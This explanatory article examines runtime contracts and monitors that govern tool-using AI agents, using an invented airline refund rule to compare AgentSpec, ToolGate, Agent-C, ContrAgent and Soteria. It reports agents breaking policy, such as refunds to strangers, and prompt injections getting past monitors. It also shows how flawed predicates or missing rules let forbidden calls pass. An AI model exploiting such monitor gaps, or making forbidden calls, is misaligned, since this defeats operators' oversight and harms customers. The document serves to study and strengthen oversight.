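# Who writes the specifications when AI agents are governed by runtime contracts

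## Background: contracts, monitors and agents that use tools

A runtime contract is a set of conditions on what an AI agent may do with its tools, written so that a program can test them while the agent runs. For example, an airline might require its customer-service agent to check a caller's identity before paying a refund. A separate program, the monitor, checks each step the agent takes against the conditions. If a step violates one, the software around the agent can block the step, ask a person or stop the run. The monitor can be exact, but how much safety a contract provides depends on who writes the conditions and how well. People write them or ask language models to draft them, and the conditions can be wrong, incomplete or stricter than anyone intended.

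Most of the ideas behind runtime contracts come from work on program correctness in the 1960s and from software engineering about twenty years later. They assume that a programmer has fixed the caller's behaviour in code.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

A language model by itself produces text. A tool-using agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that can look things up and act on the model's behalf. In the loop described in Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the application sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured request to use one of them, the application runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code always handles the request before anything happens, which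 makes a runtime contract possible.

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. Its *Tools* (2026) gives each tool a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. A call consists of the tool's name and its argument values, and the reply contains the result and a flag that marks errors.

Suppose an airline runs a service agent with four tools. `get_reservation` returns a booking's record, including its owner and price. `verify_identity` checks the details a customer supplies against the airline's files. `cancel_reservation` cancels a booking, and `issue_refund` sends money back. The airline's one rule about refunds is that a booking may be refunded only once, and only to its verified owner.

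This airline is invented, but it resembles one used in research. *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for customer-service agents, includes a simulated airline with a written policy. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps that airline, with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists tools for it, including ones for looking up and cancelling a reservation, but no separate ones for identity checks or refunds. The invented airline has separate tools for both, which keeps its rule easy to follow.

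A trace is the record that a monitor reads. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, define it as the sequence of tools the agent invoked, with the arguments and result of each. A fuller trace also holds the messages between agent and customer. Without those messages, a proper refund might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_reservation` | booking R481 | owner: customer 72; price: 240; no refund so far |
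| 2 | `verify_identity` | customer 72, security code | verified |
| 3 | `cancel_reservation` | booking R481 | cancelled |
| 4 | `issue_refund` | booking R481, amount 240 | confirmation number |

A company can put its rule in several places along this path. The easiest is the prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. The simulated airline puts its rules there, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later variant, reproduces the policy that serves as the agent's system prompt. The cancellation policy in the original *τ-bench* includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", so if the model misreads the policy, the booking system will not catch the mistake.

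Code can instead test the call, either in the application, after the model requests it and before the tool runs, or on the server that hosts the tool. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, which catches a malformed date or a negative amount. The refund rule is harder to test on the server, because the protocol keeps no session and a server cannot rely on linking one call to the previous one. A refund server can find earlier refunds in its own database, but it may not be able to tell whether `verify_identity` succeeded a few messages earlier. A monitor in the application can check this because it has the whole trace.

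A monitor can check conditions on a result only after the tool returns. *ToolGate* (2026), for example, tests one condition before the call and another before it accepts the result, but a payment may already have gone through by the second test. The protocol also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. A failed check doesn't have to end the run. Applications should pass certain errors back to the model so that it can correct its request and try again, and a monitor can report a blocked call the same way.

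### Hoare triples and design by contract

The standard notation for such conditions goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapted Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts to program texts. In the form now usual it reads

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program and P and Q are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition.

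Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For non-negative whole numbers, Hoare proves that x = r + y × q and r < y if the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that end. Hoare calls the property a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

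Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used this logic to divide responsibilities between programmers. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a call from one routine to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The courier need not deliver parcels that are too heavy or unpaid for. In software, the caller must ensure the precondition and the called routine must ensure the postcondition. If the precondition is false when the call is made, the bug is in the caller. If the precondition held but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the called routine.

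Meyer treats a missing precondition as the condition "true", which every state satisfies. By the same logic, if a tool has no written precondition, an agent may call it at any time with any arguments the schema accepts.

Meyer's contracts also contain invariants, which apply to an object as a whole rather than to a single routine. An invariant must hold once an object has been created and after every call to one of its public routines, though it may be false during a call. For an agent, the natural counterpart is a condition that holds throughout a run, such as "no booking has more than one refund". "The customer is the verified owner of the booking" is instead a precondition of `issue_refund`, and "the payment system has recorded this refund" would be a postcondition.

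Meyer wanted fewer checks. Textbooks of the time recommended defensive programming, in which the caller and the routine both test the same condition just in case. Meyer objected that the extra code makes software more complex and so creates new places for bugs. He argued that each condition should be one party's responsibility, and that a caller need not test a condition its context already guarantees. Checking conditions at runtime was mainly a debugging aid, and developers could switch it off.

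### When the caller is a language model

In an ordinary program, a programmer can trace a failed precondition to faulty code in the caller. When a language model chooses the calls, no such code exists. The same model may verify the customer in one conversation and skip the step in the next, and a sentence in an incoming message can steer it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, describe this in Hoare's terms, with the call to the model as the command C. They argue that its postcondition is never guaranteed by construction and holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

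The program calls the model, and the model's answer then leads to a call to the tool. "The customer is the verified owner" is a postcondition of the first call and a precondition of the second. Hoare's rule for sequences likewise joins two pieces of a program when the proven result of the first is the precondition of the second. A programmer can establish that link in advance if the first piece is ordinary code, but if it is a language model, a check has to establish the link on every run. The checks that Meyer's developers could switch off after debugging must therefore stay on.

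Much already depends on such checks. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. Of the models' outputs, 48% could decide which operation ran next or could themselves run as code, and 73% of those never reached a person. These figures count possible paths through the programs, not how often a path matters in a typical run. Weng and colleagues also grade constraints by what it takes to break them. A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. A constraint checked by code fails only if the check has a bug. The safest kind removes the capability altogether, for example by never offering the model the refund tool. Of the constraints that shaped the request to the model, 67% existed only in the prompt.

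Assigning fault also becomes harder. If the agent requests a refund for an unverified customer, the agent is at fault, though a better prompt or more training only makes a repeat less likely. If `issue_refund` reports success but no money moves, the tool is at fault. If the identity service supplied bad data, neither is at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles the last case by dividing each contract into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds.

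The contract itself can also be at fault. Meyer knew that a contract could demand too much of callers and advised renegotiating it, but he always treated a violation at run time as a bug in one of the two programs. With agents, a violation may equally mean that the agent acted sensibly and the condition was badly written.

Even a well-written condition can become false between the test and the call. In Meyer's example of a shared queue, one processor finds room, but another fills the queue before the first can insert anything. The airline would have the same problem with two simultaneous conversations about the same booking, since the check in each could find no earlier refund and the airline would then pay twice.

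### Observing, intervening, proving and training

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against its requirements as it runs. Leucker, in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, defines a software failure as a deviation between observed and required behaviour, and a monitor checks the current run for such deviations. Runtime enforcement also intervenes in the run. The simplest enforcing monitor terminates the program; Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, describe others that suppress an action or insert new ones. Xiao and colleagues use the same contract for both verification and enforcement, compiling it into a checker that either blocks calls live or scores recorded traces.

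Verification would give a manager at the airline a list of improper refunds the next morning. Enforcement would block them, but any flaw in the contract would then lead to customers being wrongly refused. Enforcement also can't handle every rule. According to Basin et al. (2012), Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that execution monitoring can enforce only rules whose violation shows at a definite point in the trace. That includes the refund rule but not a promise to answer every customer eventually.

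Proof before execution covers every possible run of a program or plan. He et al. have the agent write out a plan, and an automatic verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. The model that carries out the plan may still depart from it, and some plans are hard to verify fully. When GPT-5.4-mini handled 50 airline tasks, 74% of the runs with an unverified plan were free of violations. Verifying the plans raised this to 80%, and only a monitor on each call brought it to 100%. Leucker gives a more general reason for combining the two methods. A proof often rests on assumptions about the environment, and a monitor can test those assumptions during the run.

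Training changes the model. Anthropic reports that Claude uses certain standard tools more reliably because its training included thousands of successful examples with those exact tools. Such training makes bad calls rarer but doesn't rule them out. In the same airline tests, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, with the policy in its prompt and no monitor, committed no violations in 82% of the tasks, whether or not it completed them, and 11 violations in the rest. Later models may well do better, but an operator who relies on training alone still has to decide what rate of improper refunds is acceptable.

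### Conformance and faithfulness

The percentages above measure conformance, which is how well an agent's behaviour matches the contract as written. Faithfulness is how well the written contract matches what the people who wrote it meant to require. A monitor can enforce conformance, but it can't check faithfulness. Hoare wrote in 1969 that what matters most about a program is whether it does what its user intended. He offered his method for cases where those intentions "can be described rigorously", so someone has to describe them before the method can be applied.

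Suppose a developer at the airline writes the refund rule as two conditions: a successful call to `verify_identity` must come before any call to `issue_refund`, and no booking may have two calls to `issue_refund`. A customer proves her identity and then asks for a refund on a stranger's booking. The monitor allows it because the contract is too weak: neither condition requires the verified person to own the booking. Another customer does own the booking, but the payment system fails on the first attempt. When the agent tries again, the monitor blocks the call, because the second condition limits calls to `issue_refund`, while the company meant to limit payments. Here the contract is too strong and causes a false block, meaning enforcement against an acceptable action. In both conversations the monitor worked correctly, and every call it allowed conformed to the contract.

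Published results are open to the same question. He and colleagues report 100% conformance for all four models they tested, on three benchmarks. They measured conformance against a set of formulas, 24 of them for the airline. A language model drafted most of the formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand. While auditing the results, they found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing, and they corrected the set. Without that audit, the monitor would have enforced the faulty set just as exactly, and the score would still have been 100%.

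Faithfulness is harder to measure because one side of the comparison is an intention, so researchers have to substitute a second written description for it. Weng and colleagues had one AI agent derive the expected contract for each place where a program calls a model, using a functional description but not the code. Another agent extracted the contract the code actually implemented, and human reviewers checked the work of both. In 82% of the places they studied, the program ran checks both before and after the model's reply, but 63% of the expected constraints went unmet, and only 5.3% of the places satisfied their whole expected contract. The expected contracts are themselves drafts, though, so a developer who disagreed with their requirements would count the gaps differently.

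## What a runtime contract for an agent can express and enforce

A monitor that checks each refund on its own needs no memory. To check whether the customer proved their identity first, it has to store earlier calls, and to check whether the amount came from the booking record, it has to track values from one call to the next. Contract languages differ mainly in how much of this history their conditions can use. The airline's rule that the agent may refund a booking only once, and only to its verified owner, therefore takes a different form in each language.

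### Testing one call at a time

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small rule language for agents. A rule has a trigger, a list of checks and an enforcement. The trigger is an event: the agent is about to act, its surroundings have changed, or it has finished its task. When the event occurs, AgentSpec evaluates the checks, and if all of them are true it carries out the enforcement. It can stop the run, ask the user, run a prescribed action, or tell the model about the violation and let it propose something else. The airline's rule looks like this:

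```
rule @owner_only
trigger issue_refund
check !customer_is_verified_owner
enforce stop
end

rule @refund_once
trigger issue_refund
check already_refunded
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The checks describe the forbidden situation, and AgentSpec joins them with "and". A single rule with both checks would stop only a refund that was wrong in both ways, so the airline needs two rules.

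This text does not define a verified owner. Someone has to write each check as a predicate, which here is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far. `issue_refund` takes a booking and an amount as arguments, so the predicate must find the customer's identity elsewhere. AgentSpec is clearest when the danger is visible in the call itself, as with a shell command that deletes files.

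### Keeping a table of trusted facts

*ToolGate* keeps a table of facts that the system trusts, each with a key, a value and a type. Every tool has a precondition on the table and a postcondition on the table and the tool's result. After the lookup and the identity check, the airline's table might contain `booking = R481`, `owner = 72`, `verified_customer = 72` and `refunded = false`. The rule is then a Hoare triple:

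{verified_customer = owner ∧ refunded = false} issue_refund {the result contains a confirmation number}

When the model signals that it wants a tool, the system searches its catalogue for candidates and ranks them by relevance. It then removes every tool whose precondition is false and draws one of the rest at random, with probability

p\*(t) = rank(t) · 1[S ⊨ P_t] / Σ_t′ rank(t′) · 1[S ⊨ P_t′]

S is the table, P_t is the precondition of tool t, and the bracketed term is 1 if the table satisfies the precondition and 0 if it doesn't. After the tool runs, the system adds its result to the table only if the result satisfies the postcondition and has the right form. Otherwise the system discards the result and leaves the table unchanged.

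Discarding a garbled reply keeps bad data away from the model, but it could cost the airline money. If the payment went through, the table still contains `refunded = false`, so the precondition still holds and the agent may pay again. The definition also allows a precondition to read only the table, not the arguments of the proposed call. If the table describes booking R481 and the proposed call would refund R502, the precondition checks the owner of the wrong booking.

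### The order of calls

Temporal logic describes the order in which things happen. The version for finite traces, LTLf, adds four operators to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that it holds at some step, and X φ that it holds at the next one. φ U ψ means that φ holds until a step at which ψ does. ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, combines these operators with a fixed list of predicates on calls and results. With its predicates, a first attempt at the airline's rule is:

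```
(¬Call(issue_refund) U OutHas(verify_identity, "verified"))
    ∨ G ¬Call(issue_refund)

G (Cnt(issue_refund) ≤ 1)
```

The first formula forbids refunds until an identity check has returned "verified". The part after ∨ ("or") is necessary because U ("until") requires its second condition to be met at some point. Without it, a conversation about lost luggage, with no identity check and no refund, would break the contract. The second formula allows at most one refund call.

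A program can turn the first formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. This one needs three states: "not yet verified", "verified", and "violated". A successful identity check moves it from "not yet verified" to "verified", but a refund request before that check moves it to "violated". The monitor stores only the current state, however long the conversation is. ContrAgent gets the same effect by rewriting the formula after each step into whatever remains to be satisfied.

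These formulas allow some refunds they should block and block others they should allow. They don't check that the booking belongs to the verified customer, so a refund on a stranger's booking passes. They also count calls instead of payments, and count them across all bookings, so a customer who cancels two trips gets only one refund. ContrAgent can store a value such as the verified customer's number and compare later arguments with it, but the developer has to think to store it.

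A published formula can also leave out part of the rule it stands for. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends a message. The formula printed beside this rule has the same form as the airline's first one and only forbids sending until there is a confirmation. It has no term for untrusted content, so a confirmation given before the agent read that content satisfies it.

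ContrAgent's monitor tracks a contract's assumption and guarantee separately. The airline could assume, for instance, that its identity service always returns one of two fixed answers. If the assumption can no longer be satisfied, the contract becomes idle and the environment is at fault. If the guarantee can no longer be satisfied but the assumption still can, the agent is at fault. The monitor rejects the event that caused the failure in either case, but the operator learns whether to investigate the environment or the agent.

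To connect one call with another, a formula needs variables that range over calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that provides them. In its language, the airline's rule becomes:

```
before(
  issue_refund(booking=b), True,
  f: verify_identity(customer=c),
  output(f) == "verified" && state(owner(b)) == c
      && state(refunded(b)) == false
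)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Apart from small changes of notation, the result is:

∀t. tool(t) = issue_refund → ∃t′ < t. tool(t′) = verify_identity ∧ output(t′) = "verified" ∧ owner(booking(t)) = customer(t′) ∧ ¬refunded(booking(t))

Every refund requires an earlier, successful identity check of the customer who owns the booking, and the booking must not have been refunded already. The tools' developers supply two small functions, `owner` and `refunded`, that read the airline's data just before the call. This version blocks a refund on a stranger's booking but allows a second attempt after a failed payment. A developer could instead forbid two refund calls for the same booking, but Agent-C's instructions for writing such patterns rule out conditions on a tool's output, so the pattern would also block the harmless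 second attempt.

Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which is false when two conversations about the same booking run at once. The formula also has no condition on the refund amount, so a refund of 2,400 on a booking that cost 240 satisfies it.

### Where a value came from

Among the example formulas of He and colleagues is one that ties a refund's amount to the booking record. With the tool names of the invented airline, it is:

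∀c: issue_refund. ∃c′: get_reservation. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.booking = c.booking

The arrow ⇝ means that the value on the right depends on the one on the left. To prove such a condition about a plan, Soteria records which tool results contributed to each variable. An amount that the model made up would fail the condition, but ten times the price would pass because it depends on the price. The airline therefore still needs to compare the two numbers directly.

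The origin of a value also matters in defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts that block an action if its target, such as a payee, appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message, and is not among the targets the task legitimately needs. They applied these contracts to recorded attacks on 22 models in AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the contracts wrongly interfered with 0.8% of legitimate work. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the suite's own reference solutions, and an operator has no such list for new requests. ContrAgent also recognises a value by matching its text, so it cannot trace a value that the model has rewritten.

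### Limits on number and time

ContrAgent's counters track calls, numeric arguments and tokens, the units of text a model processes. The counters are kept outside the automaton, which receives only the outcome of a comparison such as "at most one refund", so high counts don't make the automaton larger. Each counter applies to a single session, so a limit of one refund per session doesn't prevent a second refund the next day. To prevent that, the monitor has to read the airline's records.

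To enforce a time limit, a contract needs a clock. ContrAgent can use timestamps from the surrounding software to check how long ago an event took place, though Xiao and colleagues leave time out of their formal model. The airline could use this to make an identity check expire after ten minutes. In Soteria's example of a 24-hour cancellation rule, the plan calls a tool that subtracts the booking time from a current time passed in as a parameter. If that parameter is wrong, the decision can be wrong too, regardless of what the verifier proved about the plan.

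### From a verdict to an action

A blocked agent has to find another way to do its task. ContrAgent sends the model a message that identifies the contract, gives a reason and, where possible, includes the required next step. Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C discards any argument of the wrong type.
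2. Agent-C reads the facts that the contract needs from the tools' data and adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. It passes the trace and the contract to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the trace that would satisfy the contract.
4. If one exists, the tool runs. If none does, Agent-C erases the call and has the model write another. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message.

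Erasing part of a model's output requires access to each token's probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so for their models Agent-C makes the model regenerate the whole call. The difference matters for small models. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of shop tasks within policy with partial erasing and 36.5% with full regeneration, though conformance was 100% with both. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the contract before a call, it still complies after any call this procedure allows.

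Soteria verifies plans before a run. Each plan is a graph whose branches depend on the results of earlier calls. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, calculates its age and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether any of the flights has already been flown. It also rejects plans that call a tool with invalid arguments or that can get stuck halfway. The planner receives the reason and can retry up to eight times. If no attempt passes in full, the best partly verified plan goes ahead, and the monitor has to catch any remaining violations during the run. Whenever the monitor blocks a call, the model can consult the plan's remaining steps and branches. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

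All of these systems give a yes-or-no verdict on each condition. Agent Behavioral Contracts instead defines compliance by probability. Bhardwaj published the framework in 2026 and declares a pending patent on it. Its contracts contain preconditions, invariants and governance rules. An agent achieves "(p, δ, k)-satisfaction" if, with probability at least p, it keeps every hard condition throughout a session and any deviation from the soft conditions either stays within δ or returns to that margin within k steps. The airline might make a ban on refunds to strangers a hard condition and politeness a soft one.

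This definition suits a model whose behavior varies between runs, and it requires the operator to choose a failure rate. With p = 0.99, one session in a hundred may break a hard condition, or up to 100 a month for an operator with 10,000 monthly sessions. The probability also depends on which customers call, so an estimate from ordinary conversations does not apply to people trying to get refunds they are not owed.

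### What "100% conformance" measures

The table gives one main result for each of four systems. For Agent-C and Soteria, the last column counts only tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| System and test | Safety measure | Without → with enforcement | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: robot tasks with household objects | Hazardous tasks carried out, by type of hazard | 0–79% → 0% | 59% → 54% of safe tasks |
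| Agent-C: 50 airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs without a violation | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| ContrAgent: 280 tasks in seven service domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden requests blocked | 32% → 98% | 91% → 90% of permitted requests |
| Soteria: 50 airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | Runs without a violation | 82% → 100% | 52% → 88% |

The table omits *ToolGate* because its evaluation reports task success but not the number of violations. With GPT-5.2, it completed 85.5% to 93.0% of tasks in the three groups of a large tool-use benchmark, two to three percentage points more than the best competing method. This is evidence that its contracts help an agent complete tasks, but it doesn't show whether they make the agent safer.

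Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky requests of 25 kinds. The agent wrote 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the requested flaw, and the rules flagged 91% of the rest. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let another 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. In a third test, with a self-driving system, rules from earlier work prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios.

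The two scores of 100% come from a different kind of measurement. Soteria's score measures agreement with the formulas of He and colleagues, and its monitor would also reach 100% with a very short set of those formulas.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C by checking whether finished traces followed the benchmark's written policies. The same team had turned those policies into formulas. They also added 34 tasks in which a customer wants something forbidden, and they listed by hand the calls that would count as harm. On the 17 of these tasks set in a shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. This is good evidence about the dangers the team thought of, but a danger they overlooked could be missing from all three of the formulas, the tasks and the list of harms.

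The choice of rules can greatly change an agent's score. Xiao and colleagues applied contracts for 37 policy rules to recorded runs of customer-service agents in three domains. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded on all four attempts and broke no rule. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in every domain. Almost all its successful runs had broken the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores on the same runs were 59%, 26% and 19%.

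Comparisons between systems have a similar weakness, since each team writes the rules for its competitors' systems. AgentSpec blocks calls as strictly as Agent-C does, so a violation that gets past it points to a gap in the rules, the predicates or the language. He and colleagues measured 62% to 86% conformance for AgentSpec on the airline tasks, depending on the model. Kamath and colleagues describe a run in which an agent under AgentSpec verified a customer and then tried to open someone else's order. They argue that AgentSpec's language can't express conditions on data held by the tools. But its predicates can be any Python function, so a different programmer might have closed the gap. For Agent Behavioral Contracts, He and colleagues measured 52% to 90%. The 52% was with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same agent scored 58% with no guardrail.

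ContrAgent's 98% is stronger evidence, because its researchers used the benchmark's own labels to determine which requests were forbidden. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software that ContrAgent grew out of. Of the two simpler methods they tested, putting the rules in the prompt blocked 94% of forbidden requests but cut success on permitted ones to 64%, while using a second model as a judge blocked 98% but cut success to 24%. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while the contracts still blocked 98%. However, the researchers compiled their contracts from procedures that the benchmark supplies in a structured form. A company whose policy exists only as prose would first have to interpret it.

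### Outcomes and events beyond the monitor's reach

Suppose the airline promises a written confirmation after every refund:

G (Call(issue_refund) → F Call(send_confirmation))

The agent can't break this promise beyond repair at any point during a conversation, because it could always send the confirmation next. Schneider's 2000 result implies that a monitor that can only stop runs can't enforce such a promise. Stopping the run after the refund would guarantee that the confirmation never goes out. Researchers call this kind of promise a liveness property, and a rule like the refund rule a safety property.

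Designers can get closer to enforcing an "eventually" promise by replacing "eventually" with "next", which turns the promise into a rule with a deadline. With this rule, ContrAgent tells the agent to send the confirmation and rejects any other action until it does. Designers can also check for open obligations when the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent of them and records a failure if they stay open. Agent-C ends a run with an error status if obligations remain open, and its proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally. Soteria can verify before the run that every path to successful completion contains the follow-up step. Even so, no contract on the agent can guarantee that the confirmation arrives, because the model may stop early or the mail server may be down.

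A monitor also misses anything the trace doesn't record. Of the prompt injections that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its work, and others affected its written reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values as arguments, so the call didn't violate the contract.

A customer's approval is harder to record than a tool call. The airline policy in *τ-bench* requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking, but that "yes" is a sentence in a conversation, and Agent-C's formulas cover only tools. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's approval, and their formulas require this call before any change. Because the agent makes the call itself, if it misreads "yes, I see" as consent, the monitor still accepts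 the call as evidence of approval.

### When the code behind a predicate is wrong

A correct formula can still let the wrong calls through, because it depends on predicates that may be wrong. The airline's predicate tests whether the result of `verify_identity` contains "verified". If the service returns "not verified" when a check fails, a simple text search still finds "verified". The automaton then moves to its verified state, and the monitor permits the refund. A test run in which every customer passes the identity check would not reveal the fault.

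The shop policy in *τ-bench* contains a real example. A refund "must either go to the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues print this condition for it:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
    || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

They call it a faithful translation, and its structure matches the sentence. But the second half tests only whether the payment method's name contains the text "gift_card", not whether the card exists or whose it is. Unless another condition or the refund tool catches the mistake, a refund to a made-up gift card would pass the monitor as conforming.

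Predicates can also depend on lists that someone has to maintain. One AgentSpec rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything except the items on its predicate's list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule wrongly blocks watering a plant that is missing from the list, and a wrong entry allows damage. This rule accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios in the robot test, so one mistake in the list could affect many tasks. The code agent's rule about untrusted websites also uses a list, in this case of approved addresses, and searches the program's text for them. Wang and colleagues note that tracing how data moves through the program would make the detection more accurate.

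How often a predicate fails depends on what it reads. One that reads a tool's name or a success flag has little room for error. Xiao and colleagues tested their contracts on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden. The contracts caught 75.1% of the runs, well below the 98% in the live test. The most influential predicate reads whether the requested action succeeded. When the researchers replaced its output with the correct answer in every case, the share rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to forbidden behaviour that the contracts did not cover.

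## The possible authors and how much they have to write

Even a better monitor can't catch forbidden behaviour that the contract doesn't cover. Someone has to write the missing rules, and the candidates are the tool's supplier, the agent's developer, the platform the agent runs on, the organisation that deploys it, the user, and the language model.

Suppose a payments company supplies the airline's `issue_refund` tool and a software firm builds the agent. A customer writes that her trip is off and asks the agent to sort out booking R481. The payments company knows that a refund call can time out after the money has moved, so nobody should repeat the call before checking its status. It doesn't know that the airline allows only one refund per booking, or whose booking this is. The airline knows both, but may not know about the time-outs. Only the customer knows whether she wants her money back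 or a seat on a later flight.

If the payments company alone wrote the contract, a stranger could collect the refund. If the airline alone wrote it, a time-out could lead to a second payment. A contract that combined their knowledge would still permit a correct refund to a customer who wanted to travel next week.

### Tool providers

A provider writes its tool's name, description and input schema, and knows better than anyone what a call changes, so it can write the conditions that apply to every caller. For example, a payment tool needs a positive amount and a valid payment method, and returns a confirmation number. He and colleagues call these conditions tool contracts and keep them separate from company policy. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes that each application ship with its own access rules, but points out that one function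 may need different rules for different user intentions. A payments company with thousands of clients can't foresee every intention.

Under the Model Context Protocol, providers write less than a contract. They can use four optional annotations to state whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. The airline could use the third to check whether a retry after a time-out is safe. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes how an application might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking for confirmation, but request it for a destructive tool. An annotation therefore supplies a condition for a rule that somebody else writes. Under the protocol, applications should distrust annotations unless they trust the server, and should treat a tool without any as destructive.

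Many providers leave out tool annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official MCP registry. The 195 that started had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Providers tended to annotate either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers).

A provider gains when agents choose its tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found in experiments that the way a description stated the tool's function changed how often models selected it by 11.6%, and that the description's accuracy changed it by 8.8%. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their tools accurately. They have less reason to add a label that triggers a confirmation dialog, because the dialog makes the tool slower to use and the provider isn't the first to bear the loss when an agent refunds the wrong person. The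 customer will complain to the airline, which can recover from the provider only what their agreement and the law allow.

### Developers and platforms

The agent's developer chooses the tools and writes the loop that calls them, so they can give a monitor access to the whole trace. The platform is the application or toolkit the agent runs on. Its makers can have it ask the user before it passes on a call, while a tool provider usually depends on the platform to relay such a question. Neither the developer nor the platform's makers know the airline's refund policy until the airline explains it. Both also have a reason to keep rules loose, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask is less pleasant to use.

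*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) examines the source code of 1,000 tool-server repositories and 41 popular open-source platforms. It counts a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimates that 90% of these tools have no confirmation step on the server. Thirty-two of the platforms have no approval step by default, although 12 of the 16 developer toolkits offer a way to add one.

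Server and application authors often rely on each other to get the user's confirmation. One mapping server skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database. It asks the user to confirm through the application, but goes ahead if the application can't relay the question. In their default settings, the applications Cline and LibreChat neither relay the question nor ask one of their own, so the deletion goes ahead without the user being asked. When Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with the 25 finished applications in their sample, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval.

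A platform could write a general rule to ask the user about every tool that its provider hasn't labelled as read-only or non-destructive. That would cut the unapproved share to 5.4%, which consists of mislabelled destructive tools. But among tools that had looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user must answer would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares this with browser security, where users click through more than 90% of certain warnings unread.

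### The organisation that deploys the agent

The airline is the obvious author of the refund rule because it knows its own policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) assigns the deployer the choice of models and tools, the policies, the credentials and the operational responsibility. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) also places the risk of a business agent mainly on its operator, citing Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

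An organisation can't always move that responsibility to the employee using the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents software that finds unapproved agents on office computers and shows the employee a notice. An early version told employees that they remained responsible for anything an agent did. The developers removed the sentence because it may misstate the law in some countries. In France, for example, an employer is liable to third parties for its employees' acts.

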